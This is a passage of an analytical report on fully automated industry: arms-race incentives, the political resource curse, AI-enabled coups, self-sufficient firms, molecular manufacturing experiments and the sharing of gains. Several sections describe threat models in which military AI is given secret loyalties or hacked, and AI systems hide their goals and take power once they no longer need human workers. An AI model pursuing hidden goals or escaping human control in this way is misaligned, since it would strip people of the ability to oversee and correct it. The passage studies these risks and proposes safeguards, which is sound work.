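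The main objection, which Patell and Guest raise themselves, is that these measures would probably not fully reassure rivals who are sure that the United States will gain a decisive advantage and wants to use it against them. But real governments would be uncertain on both points, and a modest gain in trust might be enough to prevent an attack. The worked example supports this. Suppose the rival's chance of victory will rise to 0.8, the declining state gets half the prize this year, and the rival may then either keep sharing equally or cut the declining state's share to 0.1. The declining state should wait if it thinks the chance of continued equal sharing is above about 72%. If the rival concedes the whole prize this year, 58% is enough.

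Automated production would make several of these measures harder to sustain. If American industry doubled every year, assets placed in escrow today would be worth a thirty-second as much, relative to the economy, after five years. Patell and Guest suggest adding to the deposit as the economy grows, but each payment would depend on the goodwill of an increasingly powerful country. Active shields have a similar problem, because rivals would need to know that the United States was not building ordinary weapons to replace them, which a highly automated industry could do within months.

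Timing is also difficult. Special rules for AI-designed weapons could suggest that the United States expects to have such weapons soon, which might alarm the countries it was trying to reassure. Waiting until the danger was obvious would avoid this, but the promises would then have to restrain a much stronger state.

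## Political power and control of automated industry within a state

Automated industry could change who holds power inside a country. Rulers need people to produce goods, pay taxes and fight, so people can put pressure on them by refusing. If machines did all of this work, refusing would achieve little. The nearest historical comparison is with governments that live on oil revenue. Studies suggest that this revenue helps dictators stay in power, but they give much less reason to think it would turn a rich democracy into a dictatorship.

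### Why rulers have needed people

In Binder's view, citizens the state no longer needed would be like horses, which worked fields and carried cavalry until engines made them unnecessary. The notes to an 80,000 Hours podcast interview, *Tom Davidson on how AI-enabled coups*, describe the opposite change during the Industrial Revolution, when countries needed educated and informed citizens to use new technology and keep up with their rivals, which helped democracy to flourish.

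Rulers, even dictators, also need soldiers, officials and workers to carry out their orders, and any of these people may refuse (Forethought, *AI-Enabled Coups*, 2025). Strikes and civil disobedience work because rulers depend on this cooperation. A ruler with loyal robots could ignore both, and could eventually replace even the supporters who helped the ruler seize power.

But dependence on people has not always made rulers accountable. The Soviet Union badly needed workers and soldiers in the Second World War, and it used force to get them. Historians have traced representative government in early modern England and France partly to rulers' attempts to raise taxes. But *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (Ross, 2001) also quotes the political scientist John Waterbury, who saw little evidence that taxes had led to demands for accountability in the Middle East. Heavy taxes there caused revolts,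 but not pressure for democracy.

Being needed therefore seems to help people only when they can also organise and refuse. Democracy could still depend on people being needed, in which case losing that would matter a great deal. People have been needed in every large society so far, so history cannot settle whether democracy could survive without it.

People might lose this influence late and suddenly. As long as even one essential task still needed people, those who did it could stop all production by striking, unless others could quickly replace them. They would lose that power once machines could do the task too.

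### What studies of oil states have found

Political scientists call the claim that natural resources harm democracy the "political resource curse". Ross was the first to test it statistically across many countries, using data on 113 states from 1971 to 1997. He examined how well a country's oil exports, as a share of GDP, predicted its score on a ten-point democracy scale five years later, controlling for its income, religion and earlier score. In his model, being as reliant on oil exports as Kuwait or Nigeria lowered a country's score by about 1.5 points.

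Exports of food and other crops did not cause this harm. Farming employs many people and pays mostly private owners, whereas a few workers can run an oil field and a government can easily take the proceeds. Of Ross's findings, this contrast best supports Binder's comparison, because automated factories would need even fewer workers than oil fields.

Ross also tested possible explanations for oil's effect on democracy. Oil exporters spent more on their armed forces, and countries that relied more on personal and corporate taxes were more democratic. But controlling for taxes reduced the estimated effect of oil by only 17%, and controlling for government spending by 7%. Regional history seems to matter more, since the estimate fell by about 40% when Ross controlled for whatever else sets the Middle East and sub-Saharan Africa apart.

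Countries with oil may differ from others in lasting ways that also affect their politics. Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, therefore compared each country with itself over time, using data that go back to 1800. They found no sign that resource income makes countries less democratic. Of 53 countries that relied on oil or other minerals, only eight showed less democracy when resource income was higher. Ross reported in a footnote that his result also disappears in comparisons within countries.

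Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed the same long-run data and found that the curse appears only from about 1980. Most of the earlier years contain little information, since no country produced even $100 worth of oil per person before 1918. From 1940 to 1980, oil producers and other countries became democratic at almost the same rate. After 1980, the other countries became democratic at more than twice the rate of oil producers.

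Andersen and Ross also criticise part of Haber and Menaldo's method. Oil states became somewhat more democratic over time, but other countries democratised much more. If an oil state's democracy score rose from 20 to 30 while similar countries rose from 20 to 50, looking at the oil state alone would suggest that oil did no harm, but comparing it with the other countries would suggest that oil held it back.

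Andersen and Ross attribute the change to governments taking over oil fields from foreign companies in the 1970s. According to one estimate they cite, these seizures raised governments' share of oil profits from 50% in the early 1960s to 98% by 1974. They think the money helped dictators survive the wave of democratisation in the 1980s and 1990s, but say they cannot prove it. Oil prices also rose sharply in the 1970s, so it is hard to separate the effect of owning the oil from the effect of its higher price.

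The average effect is fairly small and depends on the assumed start date. If the curse began in 1980, an extra $2,618 of oil income per person lowered a country's democracy score by one point out of 100 over five years. If it began in 1984, the drop was 4.7 points.

Lall, in *The Missing Dimension of the Political Resource Curse Debate*, tested whether missing data had biased the results on both sides of the debate. Dictatorships publish fewer statistics than democracies, and researchers usually drop any observation with a missing value, so democracies are overrepresented in their samples. Lall reanalysed seven earlier studies, filling each gap with several estimates based on the rest of the data, repeating the analysis with each, and combining the results. The reanalysis supported the later finding that oil has prolonged dictatorships since the nationalisations of the 1970s, but not Ross's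 original finding.

Lall's finding that oil also makes democracies less stable is more disputed. Andersen and Ross cite studies that found no average effect on democracies. Brooks and Kurtz, in *Oil "Rents" and Political Development*, describe a third view, that resources stabilise whatever kind of government a country already has. They think the field is perhaps further from agreement than it was a decade earlier. Ahmadov (2013), in *Oil, Democracy, and Context*, combined the results of many studies and found a negative link between oil and democracy overall, but the link varied widely between regions.

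The claim about dictatorships has the best support. In a review of the field, Ross (2015) calls the evidence for it robust. He has taken a side in the debate, but Lall reached the same conclusion independently.

### How far automated states would resemble oil states

Binder's comparison between automated states and oil states is closest for government revenue and weakest for armed force:

| What the ruler relies on | Oil-funded state | State with fully automated industry and armed forces |
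|---|---|---|
| Revenue | Oil sales, with low taxes on citizens | Output of the machines |
| Workers | Few in the oil fields, many elsewhere | Almost none |
| Soldiers and police | Many | Few or none |
| Other countries | Buyers for the oil, suppliers of most other goods | Possibly very little |

The danger may therefore be greater than it is in oil states. Their rulers still have to keep soldiers and police loyal, and many of them spend heavily to keep the public content. A ruler with a robot army would have less to fear from soldiers, police or the public.

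In another way, the comparison overstates the danger. The best-supported finding is that oil keeps existing dictatorships in power, which is more relevant to China than to the United States. Ross's model also implies that oil does more harm to democracy in poor countries. In a country of 20 million people, discovering oil worth $10 billion a year would lower the democracy score by 0.93 points if income per person had been $800, but by only 0.16 if it had been $8,000. Ross notes that large discoveries had no visible effect on democracy in Norway, Britain or the United States.

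None of these countries came close to living on oil alone, though. Fuel exports were about 13% of Norway's GDP in 1995, and its government still needed most adults to work and pay tax. Their experience shows that a rich democracy can absorb a large new source of income, but nobody has observed one whose government did not need its citizens' work.

The timing of the oil curse suggests that ownership matters. If Andersen and Ross are right about nationalisation, a privately owned automated industry might do less harm to democracy than a state-owned one. But a government might still come to rely on taxes from a few very large companies, and Forethought expects that its leaders would then have less reason to care whether citizens prospered. The companies could also become powerful themselves.

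### Seizing power with robots and factories

A coup normally needs the help of many people, which makes it hard to keep secret. If a plot involves 500 people and each has a 1% chance of exposing it, the chance that none of them does is 0.99^500, or about 0.7%. With 50 people it is 61%, and with five it is 95%. Real plotters choose people they trust, and soldiers watch what other soldiers do, so the chances are not independent. Even so, a leader who needed only a handful of helpers would have a much better chance of success.

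Forethought describes four ways to seize power with military AI. A leader could have the AI designed to obey one person, a developer could give it a secret loyalty, or an attacker could hack it. These three ways require an army that already uses autonomous weapons widely. The fourth way is to build a new force, which requires factories.

Forethought illustrates this with an invented scenario in which a company automates its own research and then physical work, raises trillions of dollars, and builds a huge base of factories and general-purpose robots. When the government tries to break up the company, its chief executive orders the robots to make tiny drones. Some "neutralise" key officials, and thousands more patrol the capital.

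The number of drones is the most plausible part of the scenario, given how many Ukraine already makes. Secrecy is less plausible because a huge industrial base would be visible from space, but the company would only have to hide what it meant to do with its factories, and without workers nobody inside could warn the authorities. The scenario also requires the company to invent years' worth of technology in months. If its industry doubled only once a year, the government would have much more time to react.

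Holding a country would be harder than surrounding its capital. Forethought notes that a few battalions have sometimes carried out a coup, but only when the plotters could stop other forces from intervening. An army that still had human officers might well fight a company that had just killed its commanders. The danger would be greater if the plotter were a head of state, because the army would be used to obeying them. Forethought suggests that a leader or senior officer might misuse military purchasing to build a personal guard.

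Robots could also make coups harder. Human soldiers sometimes obey illegal orders out of fear or loyalty, and a machine trained to refuse such orders might be more dependable. But current military AI follows instructions, and its operators are left to judge whether those instructions are legal. Commanders may not want weapons that decide which orders are lawful, especially during a war.

### Firms that supply themselves

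A government can usually control a company without using force, because the company needs customers, staff, suppliers, banks and electricity. A company with a self-reproducing industry would need few of these. It would still need land and legal permission to operate, but if the government refused permission, it might have to send police or soldiers to enforce the decision.

*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) describes a scenario in which this could lead to the deaths of almost everyone. By 2029, private robot fleets do enough mining and manufacturing to keep producing more robots. Governments feel threatened, but legislatures cannot agree on rules. Robotics workers become more loyal to their employers, who can protect them, than to their countries. One company destroys foreign spy drones and counterattacks without permission. Its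 government sends in law enforcement, the company responds with a covert cyberattack, and fighting spreads to other countries. Another robotics company, which has secretly developed a biological weapon and a vaccine for its staff, then releases the weapon.

The scenario describes what could happen and isn't evidence that it will. Critch and Tsimerman give no probabilities, and each step depends on people making a particular choice. The dates also look much too early. In the scenario, humanoid robots can do almost any human job by 2027, but in 2026 carmakers were mostly using them to move parts.

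The scenario is more useful for identifying when a dispute over regulation might become dangerous. A government can cut off a company's supplies and wait while the company still buys its chips and power from others, but if the company can make everything itself, it grows stronger as the government waits. The government then faces the same commitment problem as a state with a fast-growing rival, and has a similar reason to act early. Unlike a state facing a foreign rival, however, it can normally inspect and regulate the company's factories long before they become self-sufficient.

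### AI that no longer needs people

AI systems also depend on people, who run the power stations, make the chips and replace failed parts. If a tenth of an AI's chips failed each year and nobody replaced them, fewer than half would still work after seven years, and a power failure would probably stop the system long before then. An AI with the goal of continuing to run would therefore have a reason not to destroy or alienate the people who maintain it, even if it did not care about them.

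A self-reproducing industry would remove this reason. Its completeness matters more than its size, because even a vast industry would leave an AI dependent on human labour if it still bought its chips from staffed plants. A small group of factories would be enough to end that dependence if they could make all their own parts, including chips. In Davidson and Hadshar's sequence, AI first directs human workers, so at that stage it would still need people, though it would already be organising much of their work.

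The need for human labour is only a partial safeguard, because an AI could pay, deceive or threaten people into working for it, as human rulers have done. It could also wait until it no longer needed human workers. Forethought warns that a coup leader might unknowingly rely on AI systems that were hiding their own goals, and that these systems might take power for themselves after the coup succeeded. By replacing soldiers and workers with robots, the leader would have removed the people best able to resist.

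People could also be harmed without any attack. In another of Critch and Tsimerman's scenarios, robots become the main producers and consumers, and covering farmland with solar panels becomes more profitable than growing food. People lack the economic and political power to stop this, and most of them starve. Such competition for land is plausible if solar-powered growth continues for long enough. But governments would also have to let food production collapse, and they would have strong reasons to prevent that while people still controlled them.

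### How people might keep control

One way to prevent a concentration of power is to spread ownership. If many firms, public funds and individual citizens owned the factories, no single owner could easily use them against everyone else. Broad ownership would also give people an income that did not depend on their work. But shareholders rely on courts and police to enforce their rights, and even millions of them would have little protection if one chief executive controlled every robot.

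Law and elections may also survive after the economic need for people has gone. Swenson and Schmoll's *Ballots over Barrels* finds that Guyana's huge oil discovery has not fundamentally transformed its politics in the ways that the resource curse would suggest, although production began only in 2019 and any damage may take longer to appear. Retired people in democracies neither work nor serve in the army, yet they vote and governments pay them pensions. But they live among workers and soldiers who expect to retire one day and so have an interest in protecting pensioners. If nobody's work were needed, elections would have to rely much more on habit, law and whatever the machines had been designed to obey.

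People could keep control of something the machines need, for example by requiring a country's automated factories to buy their control chips from separate plants under public supervision. Robots and computing make up a small share of the cost of Binder's automated economy, so such a rule might give a government a lot of influence at modest expense. It would work only while the factories could not make or import substitutes. It would also slow growth if the supervised plants could not expand quickly enough, and a government in an industrial race might then drop it. The rule would not protect citizens from the government itself unless courts, legislatures or local authorities shared control of the chips.

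Running a factory is also different from controlling it. Hired managers run companies for shareholders, and in most democracies generals command the army but obey elected civilians. AI could direct every machine in a plant while people decided what the plant made and when to shut it down. People would find it harder to keep that control if the AI worked too quickly for them to check its decisions, or if they no longer understood the plant well enough to run it without the AI.

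Governments could also divide control of automated forces. Forethought recommends that no one person command enough military AI to stage a coup, and that armies use AI from several independent developers. If five authorities each controlled a fifth of a robot army, a plotter who needed more than half would have to win over at least three of them. The division would give no protection if all five forces ran the same software and one person could hack it. Forethought thinks this could easily happen if one developer's AI were so far ahead that it designed most of the weapons.

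A determined leader could remove some of these protections. But Forethought argues that even modest obstacles could prevent a large share of attempts to seize power, because many people would try only if it were easy. It also argues that powerful people have a reason to support these protections now, while none of them can be sure who would end up in charge.

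## Expert assessments of molecular manufacturing

Molecular manufacturing would fit a self-reproducing industry into a desk-sized machine. A government would find this much harder to see, inspect or cut off than a site full of robot factories. Nobody has built such a machine, so the case for taking it seriously rests on design calculations and the opinions of a few experts, some of whom have spent their careers promoting the idea. Experiments in 2025 and 2026 showed that the basic step, placing atoms by mechanical force, can work, but only for a few atoms at a time.

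### Drexler's proposal

Critics have often confused two versions of Drexler's idea. *Engines of Creation* proposed tiny mobile "assemblers" that could build almost anything. *Nanosystems*, his 1992 technical book, made a narrower case for fixed machinery that turns a limited range of chemicals into a limited range of products. Drexler considers the narrower case better supported.

Eric Drexler outlined the machinery for molecular manufacturing, which he calls a nanofactory, in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Dr. Eric Drexler, January 23, 2015* (2015). It would take in simple molecules made of common elements such as carbon, oxygen, nitrogen and silicon. Conveyors would carry them to devices tens to hundreds of nanometres across, each of which would press one kind of molecule against a workpiece at the exact point where it should bond. Larger machines would then assemble the pieces,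 following a design file as a 3D printer does. Each device would repeat a single reaction, but a factory with many kinds of device could make many products, including the parts of another factory.

Chemists call this mechanosynthesis, the use of mechanical force to direct a reaction. In a flask, molecules collide at random in a liquid, so a chemist has to choose ingredients that react only in the right places. A nanofactory would control where molecules meet, so it could use ingredients that react with almost anything.

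### Why small machines could copy themselves quickly

Smaller machines can work faster because their parts travel shorter distances. A part that is a million times smaller but moves at the same speed completes each movement in a millionth of the time. The pieces it handles shrink in the same proportion, so each cycle still processes the same fraction of the machine's weight. A factory that took a year to process its own weight would take about half a minute if every part were a million times smaller.

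Drexler gives a more cautious worked example. A conveyor moving at 10 centimetres a second, with molecules one nanometre apart, could supply 100 million reactions a second. He reduces this to one million to allow for the rest of the system, and estimates that a metre-sized nanofactory could make the parts for another in about 1,000 seconds. This is consistent with the size of the devices, since a diamond cube 100 nanometres wide contains about 180 million atoms, and a device of that size placing a million atoms a second would place that many in about three minutes.

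The estimate assumes enough energy and cooling, but both would be serious limits. Drexler suggests that a nanofactory might use five or ten times the theoretical minimum energy for its reactions, which he compares to extracting metals from ore. At 150 megajoules per kilogram, about five times the minimum for aluminium, building a one-tonne factory in 1,000 seconds would take 150 megawatts, the output of a small power station. Ten doublings would take less than three hours, and the factories would then need more electricity than Japan uses. They would have to build their own power supply as they grew, so Davidson and Hadshar's doubling time of days or weeks is easier to defend than Drexler's 17 minutes.

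### Weapons and pre-emptive attack

Drexler warned in 1986 that replicating assemblers and thinking machines posed "basic threats to people and to life on Earth". Chris Phoenix, co-founder of a small non-profit called the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, later developed the military side of this warning. *Nanotechnology as global catastrophic risk*, a 2008 chapter by Phoenix and Mike Treder, separates molecular manufacturing from the rest of nanotechnology, most of which does not appear to threaten the world.

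Phoenix described his main fear in GiveWell's *A conversation with Chris Phoenix on August 20, 2014* (2014). A factory that copied itself every day could become a billion factories in a month. Its owner could also design weapons much faster, because the factory would make each prototype on the spot. A country with enough of a lead might gain a decisive military advantage. Rivals who expected this might race to catch up or attack first, and they might destroy the country's technical base or impose intrusive surveillance on it. Phoenix doubted that deterrence would prevent this, because new kinds of attack and defence would appear too quickly for anyone to calculate the outcome of a war. He also thought attack would be much easier than defence.

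Thirty doublings would turn one factory into about a billion, but the supply of power and materials would have to double 30 times too. If each factory weighed a kilogram, copying all of them daily would take about a tenth of the energy the world now uses. If each weighed a tonne, copying them would take a hundred times the world's current energy use. Phoenix's argument therefore works best for small factories making small weapons.

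Newswise's *Massive manufacturing*, a summary of an early Phoenix report, says that an arms race based on molecular manufacturing would be less stable than the nuclear one because the weapons would be cheaper, quicker to develop and easier to hide. Mark Gubrud argued in an essay for the Foresight Institute, which Drexler co-founded, that roughly equal rivals would feel pressure to start a military build-up first. Once their forces were in close contact at sea and in space, he thought, whoever struck first would have the advantage. He applied this argument to any arms industry fully automated by advanced AI, so it does not depend on molecular manufacturing.

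Small groups might also be able to make weapons that only states can make today. Open Philanthropy's *Risks from Atomically Precise Manufacturing* (2015) identifies new kinds of drone and centrifuges for enriching uranium as especially worrying products.

Phoenix himself offered some hope, noting that people have left many dangerous uses of biotechnology untried and that petrol, which might have sounded terrifying in advance, did not become a major threat as a weapon. *Evaluating Future Nanotechnology*, a 2018 paper by Umbrello and Baum, assessed the likely effects of molecular manufacturing in several areas and found benefits for material wealth, the environment and even some military matters.

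### Grey goo

Phoenix and Drexler worry least about the best-known danger, "grey goo". In *Engines of Creation*, Drexler described tiny replicators that could out-compete plants and spread across the planet, consuming living things to make more of themselves. Freitas (2006), in *Molecular Manufacturing*, prefers the term "global ecophagy", meaning the eating of the environment.

*Safe Exponential Manufacturing* (Phoenix and Drexler, 2004) argues that manufacturing does not require free-living replicators. To survive in the wild, a replicator would have to find raw materials, break them down, power itself and carry a computer with a full set of instructions, all inside a body small enough to be hard to clean up. A nanofactory could do without most of these abilities because it would sit in one place and receive purified chemicals, electricity and instructions from outside. Its separate parts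 could not copy themselves. Drexler's *You have been 'grey gooed'* (2004) describes such systems as simpler and more efficient than replicators.

An engineer trying to build a productive factory would therefore have no reason to build a replicator, which makes grey goo very unlikely to arise by accident. The argument does not rule out someone making it on purpose, and Phoenix expects that somebody will eventually try. But a person with that much skill and malice could make simpler weapons long before then, so Phoenix and Drexler came to see deliberate misuse as the main concern. Drexler complained that the fuss over grey goo had drawn attention away from competition between states.

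### The dispute with Smalley

Richard Smalley, who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, thought Drexler's assemblers were physically impossible. He raised two objections in *Scientific American* in 2001. An assembler would need many "fingers" to control all the atoms in a reaction, and there would be no room for them because the fingers would also be made of atoms. The atoms being moved would also stick to the fingers.

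Drexler and Smalley exchanged letters in *Chemical & Engineering News*, published as *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003). Drexler replied that he had never proposed the fingers Smalley objected to. He said his machines would position whole molecules, whose atoms stay bonded to their neighbours as they react, and that enzymes and ribosomes already do precise chemistry without fingers.

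Smalley answered that enzymes need water, and that nothing working in water can make steel or a silicon crystal. If the machines worked dry, he said, Drexler would have to explain a kind of chemistry that chemists had failed to find for centuries. Drexler said that conveyors would replace the liquid and that holding molecules in position would prevent most unwanted reactions. Smalley wrote that pushing two molecules together usually produces the wrong reaction, and that he expected only "a very, very short list" of reactions to work reliably.

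Drexler had the stronger argument about fingers, because his designs do not use them. Smalley's question about the list was fair, and in 2003 Drexler could answer it only with theory. None of the experts Open Philanthropy interviewed suggested that the exchange had settled whether the technology was possible.

Smalley and Drexler also disagreed about the risks. Smalley feared that frightening predictions would make nanotechnology lose public support. Drexler argued that the dangers made research by the United States and its allies essential, and compared failing to develop the technology to "unilateral disarmament". This kind of reasoning drives the arms race Phoenix feared. By 2015, Drexler was recommending that countries develop the technology openly and together.

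### The 2015 and 2022 assessments

Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving, describes its 2015 review as a "shallow investigation". Nick Beckstead, who prepared it, had previously worked with Drexler at Oxford. The review draws mainly on conversations with five people: Drexler, Phoenix, the physicists Richard Jones and Philip Moriarty, and Adam Marblestone of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who also advised Open Philanthropy.

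Most of the experts thought some form of molecular manufacturing was possible in principle. Moriarty believed it would work only for a limited range of materials. Drexler wanted to start with soft, protein-like machines in water and use them to build harder ones, but Jones could not see how anyone would make that transition. Open Philanthropy found no scientific consensus and did not try to judge the technical arguments itself.

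The US National Academy of Sciences devoted four pages to molecular manufacturing in 2006. It identified no specific flaw in Drexler's calculations but thought that nobody could yet predict the speed, error rate or efficiency of such systems, and it recommended funding experiments. Britain's Royal Society had been dismissive in 2004, but it gave the subject only a couple of pages and seems to have been judging the universal assembler described in popular accounts.

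Drexler and Phoenix thought that a dangerous form of molecular manufacturing might be possible within a decade if researchers had enough money and agreed on a method, although Drexler did not expect that to happen. The other three expected it to take longer. Drexler blamed slow progress on the widespread belief that the goal was impossible, while Jones blamed the difficulty of the science.

Very few people were working on molecular manufacturing. The US government had budgeted over $1.5 billion for nanotechnology in 2015, but Phoenix guessed that the world was spending about $1 million a year on molecular manufacturing. The Foresight Institute had an income of $814,135 in 2013, and the Institute for Molecular Manufacturing had $2,194.

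80,000 Hours' *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing* reports estimates that Ben Snodin, a researcher at the think tank Rethink Priorities, made in 2022 after about nine months' work on the subject. Snodin put the chance that advanced nanotechnology is possible in principle at 20–70%, and the chance that it arrives by 2040 at 4–5%, but he called these numbers unstable. He also estimated that the equivalent of one full-time person was working on how to manage the technology.

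80,000 Hours, which advises people on careers, was unsure whether developing molecular manufacturing would be good or bad overall. It wanted at least two or three people to work on the subject full-time, but it also gave reasons not to prioritise it, including that there would probably be clear warning signs and that publicity might speed up development.

### Building with atoms in the laboratory

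The most direct evidence now comes from CBN Nano Technologies, an Ottawa company owned by a banknote printer, with Canadian government funding. Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle, long-standing advocates of molecular manufacturing, have co-written some of its research. The company's researchers first pulled single hydrogen atoms off a silicon surface, as Somewhereville's *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication* (2026) illustrates. In 2026 they reported adding carbon and removing silicon.

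A scanning tunnelling microscope normally moves a sharp metal tip over a flat surface. CBN reversed this arrangement, moving a flat silicon chip over a surface dotted with tall molecules that each serve as both a tip and a tool. The tool carries a pair of carbon atoms under a cap of iodine. To place the pair, the researchers first knock two hydrogen atoms off the chip to mark the site, then remove the iodine with a voltage. They turn the voltage off and bring the chip closer in steps of 50 trillionths of a metre until the carbon bonds to it. When they pull the chip back, the bond to the tool breaks and the carbon stays on the chip.

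Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026), in *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, used this method to place nine pairs in an X and to extend pairs into four-atom chains. Blue, Morin and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication*, worked on bare silicon.

| Operation | Successes | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Attach a carbon pair at a marked site | 184 of 197 | 93% |
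| Attach a second pair beside it | 71 of 73 | 97% |
| Extend one pair into a four-atom chain | 45 of 49 | 92% |
| Extend the other pair as well | 27 of 32 | 84% |
| Attach a carbon pair to bare silicon | 107 of 197 | 54% |
| Remove a silicon atom with a redesigned tool | 163 of 163 | 100% |

On bare silicon, the original tool often pulled off a silicon atom instead of leaving its carbon behind. Blue and colleagues shortened the tool's legs and swapped the germanium atom that held the carbon pair for a carbon atom, which makes a stronger bond. The new tool removed silicon every time, and they used it to cut an L-shaped pattern of about ten atoms.

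These results partly answer Smalley. The reactions were precise and took place on surfaces in a vacuum, without enzymes or water, and a small change to a tool made one of them much more reliable. But very few such reactions have been demonstrated. The carbon experiments ran at 4 kelvin and the silicon removal worked at up to 77 kelvin, both far below room temperature.

Reliability would also have to improve much further. At the rates in the table, all four steps of the eight-atom carbon pattern would succeed about 70% of the time. Even 163 successes in a row are statistically compatible with a failure rate of nearly 2%, and a diamond cube 10 nanometres wide contains about 176,000 atoms. Blue and colleagues corrected one kind of mistake by removing a stray silicon atom, so a builder might not need every step to work the first time.

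Speed is a larger problem. If one instrument placed a pair of carbon atoms every second, the 10-nanometre cube would take a day and a one-kilogram object would take nearly a billion billion years. The *Roadmap on Atomic-scale Semiconductor Devices* (2025) therefore expects that massive numbers of devices will have to work in parallel, and notes unsolved problems with power and control. Each of CBN's carbon tools also works only once, and the researchers then move to a fresh molecule. A nanofactory would have to reload its tools millions of times a second without anyone checking the result.

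*Frontiers of Longevity Science*, Somewhereville's account of the career of CBN scientist Damian Allis, presents the 2026 results as settling a question of feasibility. The results show that mechanical placement of carbon can work, but not that anyone can build a factory that way. CBN hopes to sell the technology, has applied for patents and has not made its data public, so confirmation by another laboratory would be valuable.

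The work also bears on the disagreement between Drexler and Jones about why progress has been slow. A focused, well-funded team achieved something that scattered academic projects had not, as Drexler would have predicted. But the banknote company bought the business in 2017, and the team took about nine years to reach patterns of 18 atoms, which supports Jones's view that the science is hard.

### Whether AI has changed the outlook

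AI can already do some of the laboratory work. Researchers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States trained a system that moves individual molecules to build custom materials, according to AZoNano's *Scientists Train AI to Build Custom Quantum Materials Atom by Atom* (2026). An automated operator could run a microscope day and night, but this would do little to close the large speed gap between CBN's instrument and a nanofactory.

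AI might help more with design. In 2015, Drexler listed computer work that could begin before anyone could build a nanofactory, such as simulating reactions, designing molecular parts and writing a programming language for the machines. A large search by AI might also find many more reactions for Smalley's list. However, AI did not obviously drive the CBN results. The only use Blue and colleagues report is asking a chatbot to anticipate reviewers' comments on their draft.

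Most of Snodin's 4–5% forecast, about 3 percentage points, came from a scenario in which AI transforms the economy first. He multiplied a 16% chance of such AI by 2040 by a 50% chance that the technology is possible and a 40% chance that AI would then develop it in time. Someone who now puts the chance of transformative AI at 60% would get 12% from the same calculation, and more if the AI came early enough to leave many years for developing the technology.

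There is little sign that the assessors have revised their views in this way. In late 2025, 80,000 Hours was still quoting Snodin's original estimate. It had changed its rating of the problem from "potentially top depending on fit" to "sometimes recommended", but the rest of its assessment was almost the same. The organisation accepts that automated research could bring the technology much sooner, but doubts that work done now would still be relevant after such a large change.

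### How much the judgements are worth

The published assessments are not fully independent. Open Philanthropy relied heavily on Drexler because so few other people had studied the subject. Snodin knew Open Philanthropy's review, and 80,000 Hours based its profile largely on Snodin's and Open Philanthropy's work. Their agreement that the technology is possible but distant is therefore only slightly stronger evidence than one careful opinion would be.

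Their track record is also hard to judge. No nanofactory appeared in the decade after 2015, as both Drexler and the sceptics had expected. Drexler and Phoenix had said only that one might be possible with a large, well-organised effort, and nobody made that effort. Snodin did give numbers, but putting the probability that something is possible at between 20% and 70% mostly reflects how little anyone knows.

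Experts have been more useful when they made narrow, testable claims. Smalley doubted that precise chemistry could work on dry surfaces in a vacuum, and CBN has now done some. Snodin thought microscopes were not the best route to the technology, but he said surprisingly fast progress with them was perhaps the most likely way his forecast of slow development would be wrong. The CBN results are a modest step in that direction and a reason to put the odds of faster development somewhat higher than he did.

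Most of the experts thought that close observers would see the technology coming years ahead, unless a government developed it in secret. This judgement has the most practical importance because, if it is right, governments can wait before acting. Phoenix thought that a secret government project might take as little as ten years and could go unnoticed, since it would not need to recruit famous scientists. CBN's work gives some support to both sides, because the company published its main results but outsiders know only what it chose to release.

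## Evidence on whether the gains would be widely shared

A fully automated industry could plausibly make enough for everyone on Earth to live well within a decade or so, but there is much less evidence that most people would receive that much. In earlier waves of automation, people gained mainly through their wages, which a factory without workers would not pay.

The growth calculations support the claim that total wealth would rise, but not that most people would gain or that the transition would be safe. Optimists often treat these three claims as one, though each could be true without the others. Equatorial Guinea became rich from oil while most of its people stayed poor. Western Europeans were about twice as rich in 1960 as in 1913, but fought two world wars in between.

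### What the machines could make

Much of what poor people lack is physical: solid houses, clean water, sewers, roads, electricity and clinics. Builders already know how to provide these things, but the cost of materials, equipment and skilled labour is a large obstacle. Davidson and Hadshar expect cheap physical labour to make it possible to alleviate hunger and disease too. Binder adds that machines able to build drones could also build houses and hospitals, and that robots could cook, clean and drive for people.

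Automated manufacturing could make energy much cheaper because most of the cost of wind and solar power comes from making and installing the equipment, as *Toward deep automation* points out. The essay makes a similar argument about pollution controls and about enclosed farms, which save land and water but are expensive to build. According to the essay, most of the savings would come from specialised machinery. If a device that makes one simple motion costs a hundredth as much as a general-purpose robot and works ten times as fast, a chain of such devices makes a thousand times as much per dollar.

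Factories could also make existing medicines and hospital equipment for everyone. New drugs would take longer, since researchers would still have to test them on people in trials that can last years.

Binder estimates that giving everyone a wealthy American's living standard would take more than ten times today's output. That is at least 3.3 doublings, or a little over three years at one doubling a year. But a fast-growing economy uses more of its output to build machines. If the share of output that people consume fell from four-fifths to half, output would have to rise sixteenfold for consumption to rise tenfold. Those four doublings would take six years and eight months at Binder's rate of 20 months per doubling for such an economy. If the first doubling took four years, as he expects for electricity, the total would be nine years, close to his own figure of about a decade.

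Some things would stay scarce. Trammell notes in *Capital in the 22nd Century* that much of the value of a city home comes from being near other people. More construction would not create more land in the centre of London. Building materials might also cost more during the early investment boom.

### Wages and output during industrialisation

British workers waited a long time for their share of the gains from the industrial revolution, though historians disagree about how far their wages fell behind. In *Engels' pause*, Allen (2009) reports that output per worker rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840 while real wages rose by only 12%. Over the next 60 years, output per worker rose by 90% and real wages by 123%. Allen argues that new machinery raised the demand for capital, so profits rose first. Owners reinvested these profits, and by the mid-19th century there was enough equipment per worker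 for wages to rise along with output.

*Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution* (Crafts, 2020) uses better data and finds a smaller gap between growth in output per worker and growth in wages. Output per worker rose by about 38% between 1780 and 1840, while the wage figures Allen used imply a rise of 18%. Two other estimates put the wage increase at 35% and 46.5%, although Crafts sees no good reason to prefer them.

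Crafts also finds that workers' share of national income did not fall: it was about 56% in 1800 and 60% in 1860. The share going to profits also rose, while landowners' share fell. Workers' living standards lagged partly because the goods Britain exported, such as cotton cloth, became cheaper much faster than the things workers bought. Cheap manufactured goods may likewise do little for people who spend most of their money on food and rent.

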